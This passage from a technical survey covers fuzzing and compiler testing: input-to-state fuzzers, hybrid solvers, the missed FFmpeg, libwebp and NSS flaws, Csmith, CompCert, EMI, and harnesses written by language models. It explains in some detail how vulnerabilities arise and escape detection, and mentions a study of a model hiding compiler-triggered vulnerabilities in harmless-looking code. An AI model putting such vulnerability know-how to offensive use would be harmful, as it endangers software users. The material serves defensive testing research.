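*REDQUEEN* uses a shortcut called input-to-state correspondence, which works because programs often compare bytes copied straight from the input. Suppose a file begins with "ABCD" and the program compares those bytes with "DELE". The fuzzer records both sides of the comparison, finds "ABCD" in the file and replaces it with "DELE", so it doesn't need to guess or use a solver. REDQUEEN found 65 new bugs in real software, 16 of which received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

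It also found more bugs in LAVA-M, a set of programs with planted bugs, than the makers of LAVA-M had listed, because they did not list every bug they planted. *Efficient Fuzzing by Principled Search* (2018) reports the same for Angora, a fuzzer that solves branch conditions without symbolic execution. But LAVA-M puts its bugs behind magic values, so these results mainly confirm that both fuzzers can get past such values.

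For checksums, a developer can switch off the check, fuzz the rest of the program, and correct the checksum in any file that causes a crash. The research tool TaintScope automates these steps, locating the check by tracing which input bytes affect which branches. T-Fuzz removes other checks too when the fuzzer gets stuck on them. Some of those checks may keep the program safe, so T-Fuzz must then determine whether a crash can also happen in the original program. REDQUEEN can also handle checksums automatically, even nested ones.

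Hybrid fuzzers use the solver only where guessing fails. Driller runs AFL until it stops making progress, then follows AFL's inputs symbolically and solves for the branches that AFL could not take. AFL then continues from the new inputs. *Driller* tested this on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automatic security systems run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The tool found as many vulnerabilities as the top-scoring team in the same time. But AFL got stuck on 41 of the programs, and the solver produced useful new inputs for only 13 of those.

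The programs were also written for the contest. In Eißfeldt's thread *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (2016), Zalewski called the approach viable but said such programs would not have been his first choice for a test. A later hybrid, QSYM, was designed for ordinary software. It symbolically executes only the instructions that handle input, and when a whole path condition is too hard to solve, it tries just the last part.

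These methods work best when a single check blocks exploration, and less well when the program passes every check easily and the flaw depends on a total.

### Slice number 65,535

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in the H.264 decoder of FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A language model found the flaw by reading the code.

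An H.264 frame consists of blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, grouped into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice here". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit.

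Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice number equals the marker. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last is number 65,535, the same as the marker. When a block in this slice lies at the edge of the picture, FFmpeg compares the slice number with the marker next to the block, treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real, and writes a few bytes out of bounds.

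The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers then missed it for 16 years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. Carlini and colleagues, who work for the company that made the model, concede that the flaw would be hard to exploit.

Decoding almost any H.264 video can execute the faulty comparison, so coverage tools would report it as tested. AFL's feedback doesn't reward adding slices after the first 128. A solver could easily work out that 65,535 would match the marker, but FFmpeg gets this number by counting slices, not by reading it from the file, so the solver would also need a path that goes through the slice decoder more than 65,000 times. A person reading the code could see the problem without constructing the video, by noticing that the counter can grow larger than the table's entries can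 hold, though this is evidently easy to overlook.

### Five tables in libwebp

In September 2023, Google fixed a flaw (CVE-2023-4863) in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to decode WebP images. Attackers were already exploiting it.

WebP's lossless images use Huffman coding, which gives short codes to frequent values and longer codes to rare ones. The decoder builds five lookup tables for these codes consecutively in one block of memory. The developers calculated the largest size each table could reach with a valid code, and reserved 654 + 630 + 630 + 630 + 410 = 2,954 entries. According to Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, these maximums were correct, but the decoder wrote each table before checking whether the code was valid. An image with four valid codes that filled their tables completely, followed by a particular kind of invalid code, made the decoder write past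 the end of the block before it rejected the image. In one such image, the fifth table took 414 entries instead of 410.

OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed this part of libwebp extensively. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, by the lead developer of AFL++, reports that two of the library's seven existing harnesses crash when given the harmful image, which is only 236 bytes long. So the fuzzers had a suitable harness, high coverage and a sanitizer that would have reported the error, but they never generated an input that triggered it.

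SRLabs then tried to find that input with AFL++. It ran many copies with different settings, including split comparisons and input-to-state matching, and limited the coverage feedback to functions on the path to the crash. AFL++ found no crash in three days. It triggered the flaw only when a seed already contained two thirds of the required tables, and still took about 40 hours. An earlier version of the article reported a success, but a partly corrupted file had been among the seeds by mistake.

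The decoder runs the same code whether a table is full or one entry short, so the fuzzer gets no feedback when an input comes closer to triggering the flaw. SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 specific bytes without that feedback, which gives 256²⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. Isosceles points out that many different images trigger the flaw, but even if a billion billion combinations worked, OSS-Fuzz would need around 10¹⁷ days at the 10 trillion inputs a day it processed in 2017.

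Whether symbolic execution could have found the flaw is less clear. SRLabs believes it could not, while Isosceles leaves the possibility open. SRLabs left solvers out of its experiment, and Isosceles didn't try one either.

Isosceles suspects that whoever discovered the flaw did so by reading the code. An auditor would see the fixed-size block of memory, notice that the decoder fills it without checking its bounds, and try to work out why that should be safe. Nobody outside knows whether this happened, and few auditors would have persisted that far. Even with Google's fix and another researcher's help, Isosceles needed three working days to produce an image that triggered the flaw.

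## What did random testing find in C compilers, including a verified one?

A compiler translates source code into machine code. A mistake in this translation often produces a program that runs normally but gives a wrong answer, so the crashes and sanitizer reports that fuzzers usually rely on don't reveal the bug. Testers can use differential testing instead, because several C compilers should all follow the same standard.

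*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) named the method and applied it to compilers at the computer company Digital. McKeeman thought the ugliest problem in testing was judging the results. If several compilers are given the same generated programs, a computer can run millions of them, and people need to look only at the few on which the compilers disagree.

Generating good test programs is the hard part. McKeeman described seven levels of quality, from random characters up to programs modelled on real ones. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words and symbols, although one compiler crashed because a line was too long for its buffer. Tests with correctly formed words and numbers found a compiler that crashed on the constant `1E1000`, and grammatical programs found one that rejected the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`. A program had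 to compile and run to expose a wrong answer, so the generator also had to declare variables and match their types.

### How Csmith works

A program that compiles may still be useless as a test, because two correct compilers can produce different results from it. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, after which any result is acceptable. In another 52 cases, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, the standard allows several options.

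Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that should each have only one correct output, and described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith writes each program piece by piece, picking a construct such as a loop or an assignment at random and picking again if the construct isn't allowed at that point. It then analyses the new piece, for example by tracking what each pointer could point to, and drops the piece if it might cause undefined behaviour.

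Loops complicate this, because a later statement can make an earlier one unsafe. If a loop writes through a pointer at the top and sets the pointer to null at the bottom, the first pass works but the second has undefined behaviour. Csmith therefore analyses the whole loop after generating it, and deletes statements from the end until the loop is safe.

Some dangers depend on values that exist only when the program runs. Csmith guards against these by replacing risky arithmetic in the generated code with calls to functions that avoid overflow. It can also force an array index into range by taking the remainder after dividing it by the array's length.

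When the generated program finishes, it combines the final values of its global variables, except pointers, into a checksum and prints it. The test then looks roughly like this:

```
repeat until someone stops the test:
    program = a random C program with one correct output
    for each compiler and optimisation setting:
        compile program
        if the compiler crashes: save program
        otherwise run the result and record its checksum
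    if the checksums differ: save program
```

About 10% of the programs apparently never finish, so the test needs a time limit. Nobody knows the correct checksum in advance, but with three or more compilers, a majority vote usually indicates which one is wrong.

One of the bugs that Csmith found affects this short function:

```
int foo (void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
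    return x > y;
}
```

The answer should be 0, because 1 is not greater than 255. The version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1 at every optimisation setting.

### Shortening the failing program

The programs Csmith generates are much longer than this. In 24-hour tests, it found the most distinct crashes with programs that averaged 81 kilobytes. Compiler developers ignore reports that contain a huge random program, so the tester has to shorten the program before reporting the bug.

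McKeeman had automated this step for his tests. His tool tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each change if the failure remained. It repeated this until no change worked. This often took 10,000 or more compilations, but it typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to just a few.

Automatic reduction is riskier when the bug is a wrong answer than when it is a crash. If the tool removes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program can have undefined behaviour. The compilers may still disagree, so the tool keeps the change, but the disagreement is no longer evidence of a compiler bug. Yang and colleagues used compiler warnings and run-time checks to prevent this, and did part of the work by hand. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, used the reduction tool C-Reduce,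 but still decided by hand which compiler was wrong.

### What Csmith found

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 C compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The five commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. Most of the work went into GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers:

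| Compiler | Wrong code | Crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 29 | 50 | 79 |
| LLVM | 66 | 136 | 202 |

About a third of these bugs made the compiler generate wrong code. The table is poor evidence that LLVM was less reliable than GCC. A common bug can hide rarer ones because it causes most of the failures until somebody fixes it. LLVM's developers usually fixed a reported bug within a week, which made the next one easier to find.

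Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries, machines and university overhead. Testing continued until July 2012, and *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* (Yang, 2014) gives a final total of 461 bugs.

The most common cause of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found was a faulty check of whether simplifying an expression would preserve its meaning. For example, a compiler can shorten "*x* = *a* or *x* < *b*" to "*x* < *b*" if *a* is less than *b*, because the second condition then covers the first. LLVM applied this rule with *a* = 0 and *b* = −3 because it compared them as unsigned numbers, and a 32-bit −3 then becomes 4,294,967,293, which is greater than 0. The compiled program therefore gave the wrong answer for *x* = 0. A person reading the check could have noticed the mistake, but would have had to examine a very large number of similar checks.

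Csmith reached little code that the compilers' own tests had missed, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to reach more. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite raised the share of lines executed from 75.13% to 75.58%, and the share of branches from 46.26% to 47.11%. For LLVM's C compiler, line coverage rose from 74.54% to 74.69%. The existing tests had already executed most of the code that Csmith reached, but without the combinations of language features that made it fail. As with the flaws in FFmpeg and libwebp, coverage was a poor guide to what the tests had missed. Yang mentions that the increase was also small because developers usually added a shortened version of each failing program to their test suites, so the baseline already included some of Csmith's contribution.

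Rich test programs helped find bugs. In a one-week comparison, Csmith triggered 86 distinct crash errors in GCC and LLVM, while the next-best generator triggered 33 and McKeeman's triggered 9. The compilers also improved, at least on the kind of program that Csmith generates. LLVM 2.4 miscompiled about 7.5% of a million such programs, while LLVM 2.8 miscompiled about 0.0002%.

### CompCert

One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that its output behaves as the source program should. This is a much stricter kind of understanding than an auditor's, and it takes a lot of work. According to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), CompCert has about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines defining the languages involved, and 32,000 lines of proof. Donaldson worked on formal methods for about twelve years, then turned to fuzzing mainly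 because formal methods were so difficult to apply to large programs.

The proof did not cover all of CompCert. Csmith found six bugs that silently produced wrong code in the front end, the part that reads C and translates it into an internal form, where the code was unproved. One of them affected this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert 1.6, it returned 0 because the compiler treated a signed comparison as unsigned.

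Two further bugs made CompCert generate invalid machine instructions. On PowerPC processors, the instruction that reserves memory for a function has a 16-bit field for the size, so the number can't go below −32,768, but CompCert generated one with −44,432. The proof did not rule this out because it relied on a description of the processor that left out the limit. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the code, so no faulty program resulted. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes, and Yang lists a bug that produced wrong code involving volatile variables, which need special handling because something outside the program may change them.

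Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the internal form of a program, while 49 of the 79 bugs it found in GCC were in the middle end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

Yang and colleagues concluded that writing optimisations together with their proofs has tangible benefits for a compiler's users. The evidence for this is good, because the same generator, Csmith, had found wrong-code bugs in each commercial compiler within hours. It would be stronger if CompCert had accepted the same programs as the other compilers, but CompCert lacked several features of C, so they had to restrict Csmith to programs that CompCert could compile. Some of the other compilers' bugs may depend on those features.

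The experiment also supports testing. A proof covers only formalised code and assumptions, and all six front-end bugs were outside CompCert's proof. Csmith tested the whole path from source code to running program, so it could find mistakes whether or not the proof covered that code. Partly because of these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to C's rules for converting between integer types, where several of the mistakes had been.

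Su's *EMI Testing* lists failures in later versions, from 2.0 to 2.7. For example, versions 2.0 and 2.4 gave different values, 140 and −116, for the same character constant. Version 2.7 crashed while assigning variables to the processor's registers, which is a nuisance but does not leave the user with a wrong program.

### Changing code that never runs

Csmith had to be designed carefully so that each program it generates has a single correct output. In 2014, Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su introduced a way to make new test programs from existing ones. They run a program on a fixed input, record which statements execute, and delete some of those that don't. The new program must give the same output as the original on that input but may behave differently on others, so the method is called equivalence modulo inputs (EMI).

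EMI works because a compiler has to translate a program for all possible inputs. It can't ignore a statement just because one input skips it, so removing that statement may change how the compiler optimises the surrounding code. If the program's output on that input then changes, the compiler has a bug, and the tester doesn't need a second compiler to detect it.

Later tools also insert code. In one of Su's examples, a loop calculates the remainder of 1 divided by *f*, but only if *f* is not 0. In the test run, *f* is 0. In a branch that never ran, the tool Athena replaced the statement with one that uses the remainder. GCC then moved the calculation in front of the loop, where it would happen only once, but dropped the check for zero. The compiled program stopped with a division error.

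By March 2014, deleting unexecuted code had led to 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 of them and marked 35 as duplicates. Nearly two thirds of the confirmed bugs (95) made the compiler produce wrong code, compared with a third for Csmith. Su later gives a total of 1,141 bugs, but this figure counts reports, 636 of which had led to fixes. If duplicates remained as common as before, there were fewer distinct bugs.

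### Language models as generators

Ni and Li describe why early attempts to test C compilers with programs written by language models did poorly, even though the models have seen a great deal of real code. Fuzz4All, which has a model write programs during testing, produced about 16,000 valid C programs in 24 hours, averaging 18 lines each. Only 37% of the programs it wrote for GCC were valid. Csmith produces about a million programs overnight, nearly all of them valid. Neither Fuzz4All nor a similar tool, WhiteFox, found any wrong-code bugs in C compilers. A program with undefined behaviour can crash a compiler but can't show that the compiler's output is wrong.

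Ni and Li's own tool, LegoFuzz, uses a small model only for preparation. They had the model rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects, including Linux, so that each took numbers and returned a number. They then ran the functions to discard invalid ones and learn which inputs were safe. This produced 553,246 usable functions for $394. LegoFuzz combines these with ordinary code, making one function call another or share a variable with it, and can generate 10,000 programs in about three minutes.

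Ni and Li found no compiler bugs when they compiled the functions individually. Combining the functions led to 66 bug reports, 30 of them for wrong code, and developers confirmed 58 as new. One of the bugs had been in GCC since at least 2006, undetected by Csmith, EMI and about two decades of ordinary use. The model supplied realistic pieces of code, but finding the bugs still depended on combining the pieces in large numbers and comparing the results.

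Other tools use language models to learn from old bugs. *Mut4All* (2025) has models read bug reports and write rules for changing programs. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model describe in ordinary language what made each earlier program trigger a bug, such as an array index beyond the end of the array. Other models then combine several of these features into a new program. In 24-hour tests on GCC and LLVM, FeatureFuzz triggered 167 distinct crashes, 2.78 times as many as the next-best tool. The competitors included Mut4All, LegoFuzz and YARPGen, a generator with hand-written rules. But FeatureFuzz detects only compiler crashes, so the comparison does not measure how well the tools find bugs that make compilers produce wrong code, which was LegoFuzz's main strength.

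| Tool | Bugs in GCC and LLVM | Of these, wrong code | Sign of a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith, to 2011 | 281 reported | 95 | Crash, or compilers or settings disagree |
| EMI, to March 2014 | 147 confirmed | 95 | Crash, or a variant's output changes |
| LegoFuzz, 2025 | 66 reported | 30 | Crash, or compilers or settings disagree |
| FeatureFuzz, 2026 | 122 reported, 106 confirmed | Not tested | Crash |

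The bug totals can't be used to rank the tools. As Donaldson points out, the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the program already is, including how much it has already been fuzzed, as on how cleverly the fuzzer is designed. Little of this kind of testing had been done on compilers when Csmith was used, but it had been going on for more than a decade by the time of LegoFuzz. LegoFuzz still found 30 wrong-code bugs, which suggests that the earlier tools had missed many.

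### Whether the bugs matter

Compiler developers have often objected that nobody would write the strange code in a random program. McKeeman heard this from his colleagues at Digital, and thought the complaint was well founded when a team already had a backlog of customers' bugs. C. A. R. Hoare, an Oxford computer scientist visiting the group, remarked, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time."

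Yang and colleagues checked whether ordinary users had run into the same bugs. They found eight user reports of wrong-code bugs, four each for GCC and LLVM, that developers had explicitly marked as duplicates. That is few compared with the 95 wrong-code bugs they had reported, but it's a minimum because they counted only marked duplicates. Quick fixes also gave users less time to encounter the other bugs. The developers' priorities are better evidence that many of the bugs were serious. Developers fixed almost all of them, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 GCC bugs the highest priority, which means a bug must be fixed before the next release. It's still unclear how often the bugs affected real programs.

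Rare compiler bugs matter more if someone is looking for them. Many software projects automatically compile code that strangers submit, often on machines that hold passwords or signing keys. Researchers found 9 bugs that corrupt the compiler's memory, and an attacker might be able to use such a bug to take over the machine.

An attacker could exploit a miscompilation by deliberately writing strange code that ordinary programmers would never write. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) considers systems that prove cryptographically that a program ran correctly. If the compiler has miscompiled the program, the proof is about the wrong program. In the study, a language model searched for source code changes that look harmless to a reader, because they preserve the code's meaning, but could create a vulnerability when compiled by a compiler with a known bug.

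### When compilers share a mistake

Differential testing can't reveal a mistake that every compiler makes, and if most of them make it, the majority answer is wrong. This danger was already known from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which different programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. Each version ran on a million random tests, and on a substantial number of inputs, more than one version failed.

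Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers produce the same wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers do so. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in code that works on the compiler's internal form of the program, which differs a lot from one compiler to another. Their examples fit this explanation. GCC, LLVM and CompCert each had a bug that confused signed and unsigned numbers, but in a different place, so each compiler failed on different programs.

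This result is only partly reassuring, because the experiment could not have detected a mistake common to all the compilers. Csmith also avoids most of the places where the C standard leaves room for interpretation, and those are probably where separate teams are most likely to make the same mistake. EMI doesn't solve the problem either, because a compiler that consistently misapplies a rule of C will usually produce the same wrong result for the original program and every variant of it. Finding the mistake therefore requires someone who knows the rule.

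## How much human understanding goes into a fuzzer beforehand?

Csmith could expose wrong answers only because its authors had built many of C's rules into it. Most fuzzers need less preparation, but none starts from nothing. A developer who wants to fuzz the invented parser for delete requests has choices like these to make, although seeds, a dictionary and a grammar are optional:

| Choice | Example for the delete parser |
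|---|---|
| Entry point: the function the fuzzer calls | `handle`, and not the code that opens network connections |
| Harness | Create a test user and some records, then pass the fuzzer's bytes to `handle` |
| Seeds | A valid delete message |
| Dictionary: strings for the fuzzer to insert | "DELE" and the server's other commands |
| Grammar: a description of valid inputs | A four-letter command, a length byte, then that many bytes of text |
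| Configuration | Messages of up to 1,000 bytes, at most one second per run |
| Oracle | AddressSanitizer, and an assertion that the user owns the record |

A well-chosen dictionary can save a fuzzer a lot of searching. If the dictionary lists the server's 20 commands and the fuzzer starts each message with a random entry, it produces "DELE" about once in 20 tries instead of once in billions.

### A poor harness and a good one

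Suppose a small library handles address labels. Its function `parse` turns bytes into a label, or returns nothing if the bytes make no sense. Its function `show` turns a label back into text, and copies the name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. A developer in a hurry might write this harness:

```
poor_harness(data, size):
    if size > 50: return
    label = parse(data, size)
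```

This harness never calls `show`, so it can't find the overflow however long it runs. Even if it did call `show`, the size limit would keep every name short enough to fit. It also never releases the label's memory. Because libFuzzer doesn't restart the process between runs, the memory gradually fills up, and the fuzzer reports a leak that is the harness's own fault. A better version would be:

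```
good_harness(data, size):
    label = parse(data, size)
    if label is nothing: return
    text = show(label)
    copy = parse(text, length of text)
    assert copy equals label
    release label, text and copy
```

With a sanitizer, this version reports the overflow as soon as the fuzzer produces a long enough name. The assertion also catches labels that `show` garbles. The developer doesn't need to suspect that `show` contains an overflow, but does have to know that programs show the labels they parse, that `show` needs a real label, and that the caller must release the memory. Without the check for an empty result, the harness could crash on every input that `parse` rejects, and the crashes would look like bugs in `show`.

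### The NSS signature bug

Mozilla's cryptography library, NSS, had a very similar flaw. When verifying a digital signature, it copied the signature into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking that the signature would fit. The code dates from 2003, and a change in 2012 made the flaw exploitable. Ormandy (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, found the flaw and investigated why nobody had found it earlier. NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla also ran its own fuzzers and nightly builds with AddressSanitizer, and a static analysis tool had monitored the code since at least 2008.

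Ormandy blames how Mozilla set up the fuzzing. Mozilla fuzzed each component separately, and the harness for the decoder, which turns raw bytes into objects such as keys, discarded these objects without using them to verify anything. The fuzzers also limited inputs to 10,000 bytes, although NSS accepts larger ones. Some harnesses ran the code for verifying certificates, but always with the same fixed certificates. No harness could give this code an oversized signature, but it looked well tested because OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage results of all the harnesses.

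The size limit probably mattered least, because the signature in Ormandy's demonstration is only 2,076 bytes long. He found the flaw with an experimental fuzzer that tracks chains of function calls and recombines pieces of certificates, but he thinks even rudimentary fuzzing could have found it years earlier. Unlike the libwebp flaw, this one did not require an improbable input. A harness that decoded a certificate and then verified it would probably have exposed the flaw.

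Faulty harnesses are fairly common, even in well-maintained projects. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's audit of 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz runs for 70 C and C++ projects. The audit reported 53 faults, and the projects' developers confirmed 45 of them. Fourteen of the faults caused false alarms. Others left the harness testing very little, and repairing one such harness, for the library libyaml, increased its coverage about 14-fold in a one-minute run. A harness for OpenSSL called the library's functions in the wrong order. After the order was corrected, the harness exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's code for the DES cipher for over 25 years.

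The audit checked whether each harness was free of bugs and used the library correctly. It did not check whether the harness tested the most useful functions, because Sheng and colleagues left that choice to the library's developers. Mozilla's decoder harness might therefore have passed the audit.

### Seeds

A good seed supplies information about the input format that nobody has to write down. In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues ran AFLFast for ten hours on readelf, a tool that displays the contents of compiled programs. AFLFast covered less than 1% of readelf's code when it started from a file of ordinary text characters, and about 38% when it started from one valid compiled program. REDQUEEN's developers had used the same text file as the seed in a comparison where AFLFast did badly, so that comparison partly measured the choice of seed.

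Their main experiment took more than 33 years of processor time and compared several ways of choosing seeds, with thirty 18-hour runs for each combination of program, fuzzer and seed set. The best general approach was to collect many files and keep a small subset that covers the same code as the full collection. Without this step, duplicates can clog the fuzzer's queue. The tool that picked the subset made little difference. The OSS-Fuzz project Suricata supplied 62,726 seeds, which Herrera and colleagues reduced to 145. Only 135 of the 363 OSS-Fuzz projects they examined supplied any seeds.

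Starting from an almost empty file worked surprisingly well for some bugs. The fuzzer found 41 bugs this way, and for 21 of them no other starting point was faster. However, it also missed more bugs than with any other starting point. In a font library, for example, it never built the composite character needed to reach one part of the code.

Good seeds can make up for missing feedback, as in Zalewski's test on GNU patch. When *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* compared fuzzers on FFmpeg, AFL produced hundreds of crashing inputs from an empty file, while its black-box version produced none. The black-box version produced about 5,000, more than AFL did, when both started from randomly generated videos. These crashing inputs may represent only a few bugs.

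Seeds sometimes already trigger the bugs a fuzzer is meant to find. In Magma, a benchmark of programs with known bugs, the seeds for PHP's image code included the developers' own test images for three of the bugs, and the fuzzer triggered all three without modifying the images. Using developers' tests as seeds makes a benchmark unfair, but it is sensible in practice. According to Mozilla's *Fuzzing NSS*, NSS now comes with a tool that records the data passing through its functions during ordinary tests and saves it as seeds.

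### Grammars

Random changes to a JavaScript program usually make it invalid. A fuzzer with a grammar can swap whole expressions or statements and keep the program well formed. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing with Grammars* credits LangFuzz, which reuses fragments of existing programs, with more than 2,600 bugs in JavaScript interpreters. Fratric (2021) reports that Domato, his grammar-based generator, found over 40 vulnerabilities in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Much of the work of building such a fuzzer has to be repeated for each format. Hodován and Kiss (2025) point out in *Grammarinator Meets LibFuzzer* that fuzzers built for one format are not effective on others.

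Grammars can also prevent a fuzzer from finding some bugs. The image that triggered the libwebp flaw contained an invalid code, so a generator that wrote only valid images would never have produced it.

Fratric describes two less obvious weaknesses in Project Zero's *mutational grammar fuzzing* (2026). His example is a bug in libxslt, a library that transforms XML documents. A file triggers the bug by passing the result of the function `document()` to the function `generate-id()`. A fuzzer may already have one file that calls `document()` and another that calls `generate-id()`, which together cover the same code as the file that triggers the bug. If the fuzzer then puts both calls into one file without connecting them, that file is closer to triggering the bug but adds no coverage, so the fuzzer discards it. Random recombination will eventually connect two functions, but connecting three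 or more takes increasing amounts of computing time.

The other weakness is that the saved files become very similar, because the fuzzer saves a file as soon as a small change adds coverage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Fratric addresses this by restarting regularly. Each fuzzer starts with no files and runs alone for an hour, then exchanges files with a central store and runs for another hour. It then sends its new files to the store, and a fresh fuzzer replaces it.

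Fratric tested restarts on an older version of libxslt with four week-long sessions. Two ordinary sessions found 5 and 2 unique crashes, and both sessions with restarts found more. Since the ordinary sessions differed so much, single runs can't establish how large the benefit is. Fratric thinks casual users may not notice these weaknesses, so some knowledge of how fuzzers fail is useful too.

Fuzzing an operating system kernel requires descriptions of actions as well as data. Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, and many calls work only after others. To read a file, for example, a program needs the handle it received when it opened the file. Google's kernel fuzzer, syzkaller, therefore works from descriptions of what each call accepts and returns. Other kernel fuzzers use knowledge about hardware. SATURN, mentioned in *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems*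 (2025), sorts its inputs by type of device, such as printers or keyboards, and chooses those that suit the attached device.

### Fuzzilli's intermediate language

Some bugs can be triggered only by a program that makes sense as well as being grammatical. When JavaScript code has run often enough, the browser's just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into faster machine code, based on the values the code has handled so far. If a function has only added integers, the compiler produces code for integers, preceded by a check that the values are still integers. The compiler also removes checks that its analysis marks as redundant.

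*FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in WebKit, CVE-2018-4233, in which the compiler wrongly assumed that creating an object could not affect anything else. A script could attach its own code to that step and use it to change the type of an array. The compiled code then treated a number as a memory address.

To trigger a bug in a JIT compiler, a program has to run the same code many times in the same way and then do something unexpected. If it stops with an error too early, the compiler never starts. Older fuzzers avoided this by wrapping every statement in a construct that catches errors, but the compiler treats wrapped code differently. When Groß and colleagues added the construct to programs that had exposed bugs, most no longer did.

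Their fuzzer, Fuzzilli, therefore doesn't mutate JavaScript directly. It mutates programs in an intermediate language, similar to those that compilers use internally, and translates the result into JavaScript. A short program might look like this:

```
v0 = LoadInt 10
v1 = LoadInt 3
v2 = BinaryOperation v0 + v1
```

One of Fuzzilli's mutations replaces an input, which could turn `v0 + v1` into `v0 + v0`, and another changes an operation, such as `+` to `*`. Fuzzilli can also insert new code, or copy an instruction from another program together with everything it depends on. Every program has to define its variables before using them and close every loop it opens. A simple type system helps the code generators avoid obvious errors, such as calling something that isn't a function. Between 50% and 75% of the programs Fuzzilli generates finish without an error, and it builds only on those.

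Fuzzilli starts with a one-line program, so people supply almost no knowledge through seeds. They put their knowledge into the intermediate language and the code generators, some of which target features that have often caused bugs. To save time, Groß and colleagues also changed the browsers' settings so that the JIT compiler starts after roughly 100 runs of a function. Over six months, in week-long sessions on around 500 processor cores, Fuzzilli found 17 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox.

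*FuzzJIT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the generated code into a template that triggers the JIT compiler and checks for wrong results, so it can also find bugs that don't cause a crash. In one month, this exposed 33 new bugs in four JavaScript engines.

### Harnesses written by language models

A shortage of harnesses helps explain why OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of an average project's code in August 2023. Google thought adding harnesses was the most effective way to raise this figure, but the people who would have to write them are often volunteers, so it asked a language model to write them instead. The first attempts did not compile. After Google improved its instructions to the model, coverage of the XML library tinyxml2 rose from 38% to 69% without further human help. Google estimated that doing the same by hand would take at least a day for tinyxml2 and several years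 for all OSS-Fuzz projects.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found with harnesses that a model had written or improved. By then the model could also correct mistakes that appeared only when the harness ran. One harness had tried to open data in a database table that didn't exist, so the model added a step to create it. Model-written harnesses had increased coverage in 272 projects, in one case from 77 lines to 5,434.

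One of the 26 vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and Google believes no existing harness could have found it. Another was in a function in the cJSON library that already had a human-written harness. Finding these bugs after hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing is good evidence that the projects needed new harnesses more than computing time. It is weaker evidence that models write better harnesses than people, because a person writing new harnesses for the same code might have found the same bugs.

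Harnesses written by language models cause many false alarms. In one of Google's examples, a harness freed memory that the compression library snappy still needed, and AddressSanitizer reported the same kind of error as it would for a real bug in snappy. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports real memory errors in several projects, including the libraries exiv2, lcms and libssh. It also attributes false alarms to the models' poor grasp of what functions mean and which part of a program should free memory. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 94% of crash reports were false. When they contacted the developers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about harnesses written with AI, 58% never replied, and those who did worried mainly about false reports.

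QuartetFuzz has a model study a library before writing a harness for it. The model reads the documentation, the code and existing programs that use the library, and must give a file and line number for each rule it notes down. After writing the harness, it tries to break it with inputs designed to reveal mistakes. In ten-minute runs on 100 test cases, QuartetFuzz's harnesses covered about as much code as those written by the libraries' developers.

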